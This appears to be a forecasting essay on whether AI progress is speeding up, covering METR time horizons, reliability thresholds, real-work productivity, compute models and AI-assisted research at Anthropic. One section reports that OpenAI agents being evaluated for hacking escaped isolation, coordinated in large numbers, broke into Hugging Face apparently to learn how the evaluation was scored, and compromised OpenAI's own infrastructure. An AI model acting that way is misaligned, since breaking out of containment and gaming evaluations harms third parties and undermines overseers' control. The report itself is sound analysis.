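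Some of those failures may have nothing to do with the agent's skill. People at work sometimes ask for things that are ambiguous or impossible, and the tools an agent needs may be broken. Suppose 15% of requests fail for such reasons, whatever their length. The agent must then succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a β of 1, this lowers its 80% horizon from a quarter of its true 50% horizon to a sixteenth, while its measured 50% horizon is only 30% below the true one. If 20% of requests failed for these reasons, no task would be short enough for the agent to reach 80%.

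A constant share of impossible requests would lower the 80% horizon without changing its growth rate. But a rise in that share from 10% to 15% would halve the horizon, cancelling out one doubling of skill. This could easily happen as researchers start trusting agents with vaguer requests. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for impossible tasks and faulty tools, and he reports that the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

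Epoch AI points out that real tasks often need a success rate of 95% or more. With a β of 1, a model's 95% horizon is only a nineteenth of its 50% horizon. For someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, slow growth at high thresholds may matter more than fast growth at 50%. That combination would mean that agents are becoming able to attempt much longer jobs without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

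Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published comparable results. The strongest evidence of a second acceleration in general ability comes from Anthropic's internal models, so a slow trend at OpenAI wouldn't disprove that acceleration.

### A lower level, a slower rate or a delay

A gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and on real work could have three explanations. AI may be worse at real work by a constant factor, it may be improving more slowly there, or its performance on real work may follow the same path as on benchmarks after a delay.

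While the benchmark trend is steady, the real-work trend looks the same whether it trails by a constant factor or a constant delay. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling. Once the benchmark trend speeds up, the real-work trend should speed up immediately if the factor is constant, or about 18 months later if the delay is constant.

| Claim | Real work after benchmarks speed up | Gap |
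|---|---|---|
| Lower level | Speeds up at the same time | Stays the same |
| Delay | Speeds up later | Widens, then stays the same |
| Slower rate | Keeps improving more slowly | Keeps widening |

For example, suppose real work is 18 months behind the benchmarks, and the benchmark doubling time drops from 4.7 months to 3. At first, the tasks AI can complete on benchmarks are 14 times as long as those it can complete in real work. Over the next 18 months this ratio grows to 64, because real work is still following the older, slower benchmark trend, and then it stops growing. Someone who looked only at those 18 months would think the gap was going to keep growing.

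A gap that widened in 2026 could therefore mean either that gains reach real work after a delay or that real work is improving at a lastingly slower rate. OpenAI's current level is consistent with a delay of about 20 months, since the best models of early 2025 had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes on METR's tasks, close to Naam's estimate for real work at OpenAI in October 2026. If the delay stays at 20 months, the acceleration seen on benchmarks in late 2024 should have begun to appear in OpenAI's research tasks around the middle of 2026, and the 80% horizon on those tasks should grow much faster in 2027 than Naam found for the summer. If it doesn't, his claim of a slower rate will look much stronger.

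METR's original study rated its tasks for 16 features that make real work harder than a test. No model completed more than 30% of the messier half, which Witkin thinks METR should have treated as its main result. But Todd points out that models improved at about the same rate on the messier tasks as on the others. This suggests that messiness lowers models' performance without slowing their improvement, although none of the tasks were as messy as original research. METR says on its tracker that it expects horizons for economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, though its studies of other fields have found similar exponential trends.

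Witkin argues that errors in METR's human times could distort the growth rate as well as the level. Experts in the right field might be much faster than METR's recorded times on long tasks but only slightly faster on short ones, which have less room for improvement. The longest tasks would then take people much less time than METR's chart suggests, and the true doubling time would be longer. He adds that about a third of the tasks in METR's largest source have public solutions, so models may have memorised some of the answers.

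If Witkin is right about experts, the published rate of progress is too high, but most of the evidence that the rate has changed still holds. Suppose that each doubling of METR's task length is only 0.8 of a doubling for an expert. A doubling time of 7 months would become 8.8 months, and one of 3.5 months would become 4.4, so the later trend would still be twice as fast as the earlier one. The error would create a false acceleration only if METR overstated each doubling more for long tasks than for short ones.

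A lower level therefore isn't evidence against acceleration. To refute acceleration in real work, Naam would need results from before and after the supposed change, but OpenAI's series begins only in January 2026.

### From code to finished software

Another way to look for gains is to check whether people who use AI produce more. This avoids defining a task or estimating how long it takes. But output also depends on the other steps needed before anyone can use the work.

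METR studied one step in that process by asking maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified whether they would accept AI-written patches. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the automatic tests. Acceptance also seemed to be rising more slowly than test scores, though METR considered that result only suggestive. The agents could not revise their patches in response to reviewers' comments, as human programmers normally would, so the study may understate what they can achieve in practice.

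In a study of 802 developers, He and colleagues found that pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code, rose to 2.09 times the baseline. The share that projects merged stayed flat, as did the share that they later reverted, so about twice as many changes entered the code. This counts against the idea that AI mostly produces code that reviewers reject. However, a count of changes doesn't show how useful each one is, and reverts only capture mistakes that someone noticed.

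Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise correspondingly, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

Such a difference is what we would expect if coding is only part of the work. Suppose coding takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to users. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, a team can produce 30% more releases:

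1 / (0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8) = 1.30

If coding speed then doubles again, releases rise by only about 9%, to 42% above the starting level. Releases could therefore grow slowly even while coding skill accelerates. OpenAI similarly expects that in its own research, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of people's effort and become the main bottlenecks.

Some signs suggest that the agents are useful inside OpenAI. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel also fell. In August, the number of experiments per active researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though the company also had far more computing power. Infobae reports that in a small internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the latest internal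 model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model.

None of these measures shows a change in the pace of AI progress. The support channel became quieter partly because agents are good at a particular kind of troubleshooting, and poll preferences can change sharply once a tool becomes worth using. If someone tracked pull requests and releases for several years with the same method, we could see whether each new generation of models adds more than the previous one did.

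### Attacks on real organisations

The most direct evidence of hacking ability outside a test is an accidental break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's agents broke in between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

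On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that runs its training environments after finding that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

The breach shows that skills measured in tests can carry over to a real company's systems, which AISI's simulated networks can't show on their own. It doesn't show what one agent could do with a fixed budget, because hundreds of agents took part. It also doesn't show how much better the agents were than earlier models, since nobody had run those models against the same target.

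Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Some later coverage still got this wrong, including an iXBT article that described the attackers as Hugging Face's agents. When outside criminals use AI, investigators may have only the traces left on the victim's systems, and may be unable to tell from them whether a person or an agent did the work.

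Government analysts have access to more evidence than the public does. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which assesses current threats and projects them to 2028, comes from a team that combines classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources. This evidence can include attacks that the victims never disclosed, but outsiders can't use it to calculate a trend or check whether attacks have grown faster than before.

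Like CVE counts, a public count of AI-assisted attacks would reflect people's effort as well as the models' skill. It would also depend on how often someone discovers both the attack and the use of AI in it. If twice as many attackers used AI and investigators became twice as good at recognising it, the count would quadruple even if the models had not improved.

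## Whether the faster pace can last

AI progress may have sped up in 2024 because companies began putting a growing share of their computing power into reinforcement learning. If so, the faster pace is temporary, because that share can't keep rising. But the pace may last, or even increase, if AI is now speeding up AI research.

### The rising share of reinforcement learning

METR's time horizons grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2019 to early 2025, and grow about 10-fold a year at the doubling time reported in November 2026. Faster growth in total compute doesn't seem to explain the change, since *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that OpenAI's research and development compute grew at a roughly constant rate from 2018 to 2025.

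Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards started from a small share of total compute, so companies could expand it much faster than the total. Suppose total compute grows 3.3 times a year, and the share used for reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 40% over two years. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows about 440 times over the two years, or about 21 times a year. After that, the share can't rise much further. If it stays at 40%, compute for reinforcement learning grows only as fast as total compute, 3.3 times a year.

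On this argument, time horizons would then go back to doubling about every seven months, but models would keep the ability they had gained. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every 7 leaves horizons about 11 times as long as they would otherwise have been, a gain that would have taken two more years at the old pace. By 2030, the fast years might look like a one-time jump spread over two years.

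No such slowdown had appeared in public models by November, and outsiders can't tell how close companies are to the limit. If one new training method could speed up progress without faster growth in total compute, companies may find another that does the same.

### A model that ties progress to compute

Whitfill and colleagues give a more formal reason to expect a slowdown. In their model, a time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by A, the efficiency of the algorithms. Companies improve their algorithms by running experiments, which use compute too:

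yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, A also settles into steady growth, at λ/β times the rate of E (measured on a logarithmic scale). Time horizons therefore grow in proportion to total compute, as long as training and experiments each take a fixed share of it:

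future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

If compute grows half as fast, a doubling time of 7 months becomes 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their theory on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family includes small and large versions built with nearly the same algorithms. Horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both, although the rise levelled off somewhat for the largest versions. The researchers call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

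OpenAI projects that compute will grow at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under those projections, the model's date for a 50% horizon of one month moves from 2029 to 2033. The delay for an 80% horizon of one month is longer, at seven years, because 80% horizons are shorter and have further to grow during the slow period.

These dates already look too late. METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was 16 hours in April 2026. If horizons double every 110 days, they reach a working month of 167 hours around April 2027. Even if they double only every seven months, they get there in spring 2028. The forecast starts from a steady seven-month trend, which doesn't fit METR's later data. Growth in compute may still set the underlying pace, but it is projected to slow too late to hold back progress in 2027.

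Rising revenue could sustain the faster pace for longer, because it pays for more compute. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annualised rate of 8 times so far in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's about 10 times, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing that fast once it earns most of the industry's revenue.

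The model also assumes that compute, not researchers' labour, limits progress, so it rules out any acceleration from AI doing research. METR's study of Anthropic is the best available evidence on whether this acceleration has begun.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to a summary quoted by Zvi, the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic turned down a few requests for data, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

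Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic seemed to make about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae, it attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. By that estimate, if Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times their earlier pace, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without its help they would still be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

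The 80% applies to October 2026. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's contribution grew over time. One of those causes could be a rising share of training compute spent on reinforcement learning, since a company can raise that share without increasing its total compute any faster, but the published report doesn't establish whether it was.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

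Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR raised the estimate to 1.9 by adding newer, unreleased internal models. The study covers three such models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October.

METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it isn't confident of this because its view changed several times during the study. Anthropic redacted parts of the roughly 100-page report, including METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster.

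### Do the estimates conflict?

Anthropic's estimate in September was lower than METR's. According to Zvi, its technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Because 1.5 is a minimum, the two estimates are compatible if they refer to the same quantity. METR also had results from models that finished training after that report came out.

The disagreement over Anthropic's public risk report from August is harder to explain by timing. METR compared the report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. McCandlish promised that Anthropic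 would publish its own analysis of where it stands.

Other figures that sound as if they conflict measure different things.

| Measure at Anthropic | Increase | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of progress on the company's capabilities index | 1.9 times | How fast models improve at easily checked tasks |
| Output per researcher, as estimated by Kwa | More than 2 times | How much more research one person does with coding agents |
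| Code merged per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | The amount of code, compared with 2021 to 2024 |
| Staff members' own estimates, October 2026 | About 12 times | How productive people feel with the best internal model |

The staff estimates are the weakest of these. They come from informal polls, and METR considers them very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a survey with a small sample and poorly designed questions. It also argued that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all the research itself.

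Counts of code are more objective, but coding is only part of research. Kwa (2026) estimates that if the new code is as useful per line as the old, eight times as much code still means each researcher gets more than twice as much done. Others at METR disagree with that conclusion.

A simple version of the calculation shows why research grows so much less than code. Suppose research output depends on code with a weight of one-third and on everything else with a weight of two-thirds. With everything else unchanged, eight times as much code then gives only twice as much research (8^(1/3) = 2). If code and other work had to grow in fixed proportions, doubling research would also require doubling everything else, and most of the extra code would be wasted.

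Even a twofold gain per researcher doesn't mean models improve twice as fast, because researchers also need compute for their experiments. A better test would compare the same researchers with and without AI. The Decoder reports that METR says such an experiment would be extremely informative but hard to organise. In some of METR's earlier work, people using AI did worse than people working without it.

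METR's result still surprised well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

### When experiments limit the gain

Whitfill and colleagues also sketch a version of their model in which both labour and experiments matter. If doubling both would double the speed of research, the formula is:

research speed = labour^α × experiment compute^(1−α)

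The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly research speed depends on labour. If AI doubles the speed of research labour while experiment compute stays on its earlier path, research speeds up by a factor of 2^α. When α is one-half, the factor is about 1.41, so algorithms improve about 41% faster instead of 100% faster.

The effect on models is smaller still, because part of their improvement comes from larger training runs, and faster research doesn't directly make those runs larger. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year, while compute grew at a similar rate. If each accounts for half of overall progress, the results are as follows.

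| Weight of labour (α) | Speed of algorithmic progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.19 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.21 |
| 0.75 | 1.68 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.50 |

If research labour and compute for experiments are given equal weight, doubling the labour makes models improve about 21% faster. Even if compute didn't matter at all, the gain would be only 50%.

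Nobody knows the true value of α, but a survey in OpenAI's November report gives a rough idea. Researchers said what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If those losses would hurt research equally, α is about 0.4. The same answers imply that the agents make research only about 23% faster, far less than METR's figures suggest for Anthropic. (People may also be reluctant to trade away colleagues, so neither number is reliable.)

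With α at one-half, AI would have to make research labour about six times as productive to match METR's estimate that it sped up overall progress by 1.7 times. That is well above the minimum in Kwa's estimate and about half of what Anthropic's staff reported. If the staff's reports are far too high, either compute limits research less than it does in this example or METR attributes too much of the acceleration to AI.

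A single doubling of labour also wouldn't raise the rate of progress permanently, because ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. If β is 1, the initial 41% speedup in algorithmic progress shrinks to about 17% after seven months and 9% after a year. The company keeps its better algorithms, but its models end up improving at nearly the old rate, so the doubling produces another one-time jump, though a gradual one.

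The acceleration can last only if AI's contribution keeps growing. On the same assumptions, effective research labour would have to double about every six weeks to keep overall progress at twice its old rate. More agents could provide some of that growth, and better agents could provide more, but only if people can find useful work for them.

Better models may also speed up the research that produces the next models, but that doesn't guarantee endless acceleration. If each gain leads to another half as large, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., or twice the first gain, and the effect dies out unless something else renews it. The loop can sustain itself only if each gain leads to another at least as large. METR's twofold speed-up doesn't show which is happening, since either could produce it over a single year.

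Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect at least some speed-up but say that limited compute and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could reduce it. They recommend that companies track how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to compute rather than staff. Several years of this data would help show whether labour or experiments are the main limit on progress.

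### What each case predicts for 2027

If expanding reinforcement learning stops producing gains, coding horizons should return to doubling about every seven months. If AI helps with research just enough to make up for those lost gains, public models could keep improving at close to their current pace. If its help grows well beyond that, they could improve even faster. The last row below shows what would happen if the current pace doubled.

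| Case | Doubling time in coding | Growth over 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning stops adding to the pace | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Public models keep their current pace | 110 days | 10 times |
| AI research doubles that pace | 55 days | 100 times |

In AISI's trend, hacking horizons double every 4.7 months. If they start 2027 four months ahead of that trend but slow to doubling every seven months, they will be back on it by the end of the year. If they keep doubling every 4.7 months, the lead will stay at four months. If they double twice as fast as the trend, the lead will grow by one month every month and reach 16 months by the end of the year.

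Exploit writing could keep improving quickly for a while after progress in coding slows. If companies now train models directly for security, which Anthropic says it did not do with Mythos Preview, they could start with a small share of compute and increase it quickly, as they did with reinforcement learning in general. But if hacking ability comes mostly from better coding, progress in both should slow together, perhaps with a delay for hacking while models learn to finish tasks that earlier ones almost completed.

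Companies could also choose to slow down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to do so, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. If companies held back their models, public results would slow much as they would if reinforcement learning had reached its limit.

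Results from the first half of 2027 probably won't be enough to distinguish between the cases. After six months, horizons that double every 110 days will have grown 3.2 times, compared with 1.8 times if they double every seven months. The uncertainty in a single model's measured horizon can easily be larger than that difference. By the end of the year the gap would be threefold, and results from several models should be enough to show it if testers have long enough tasks.
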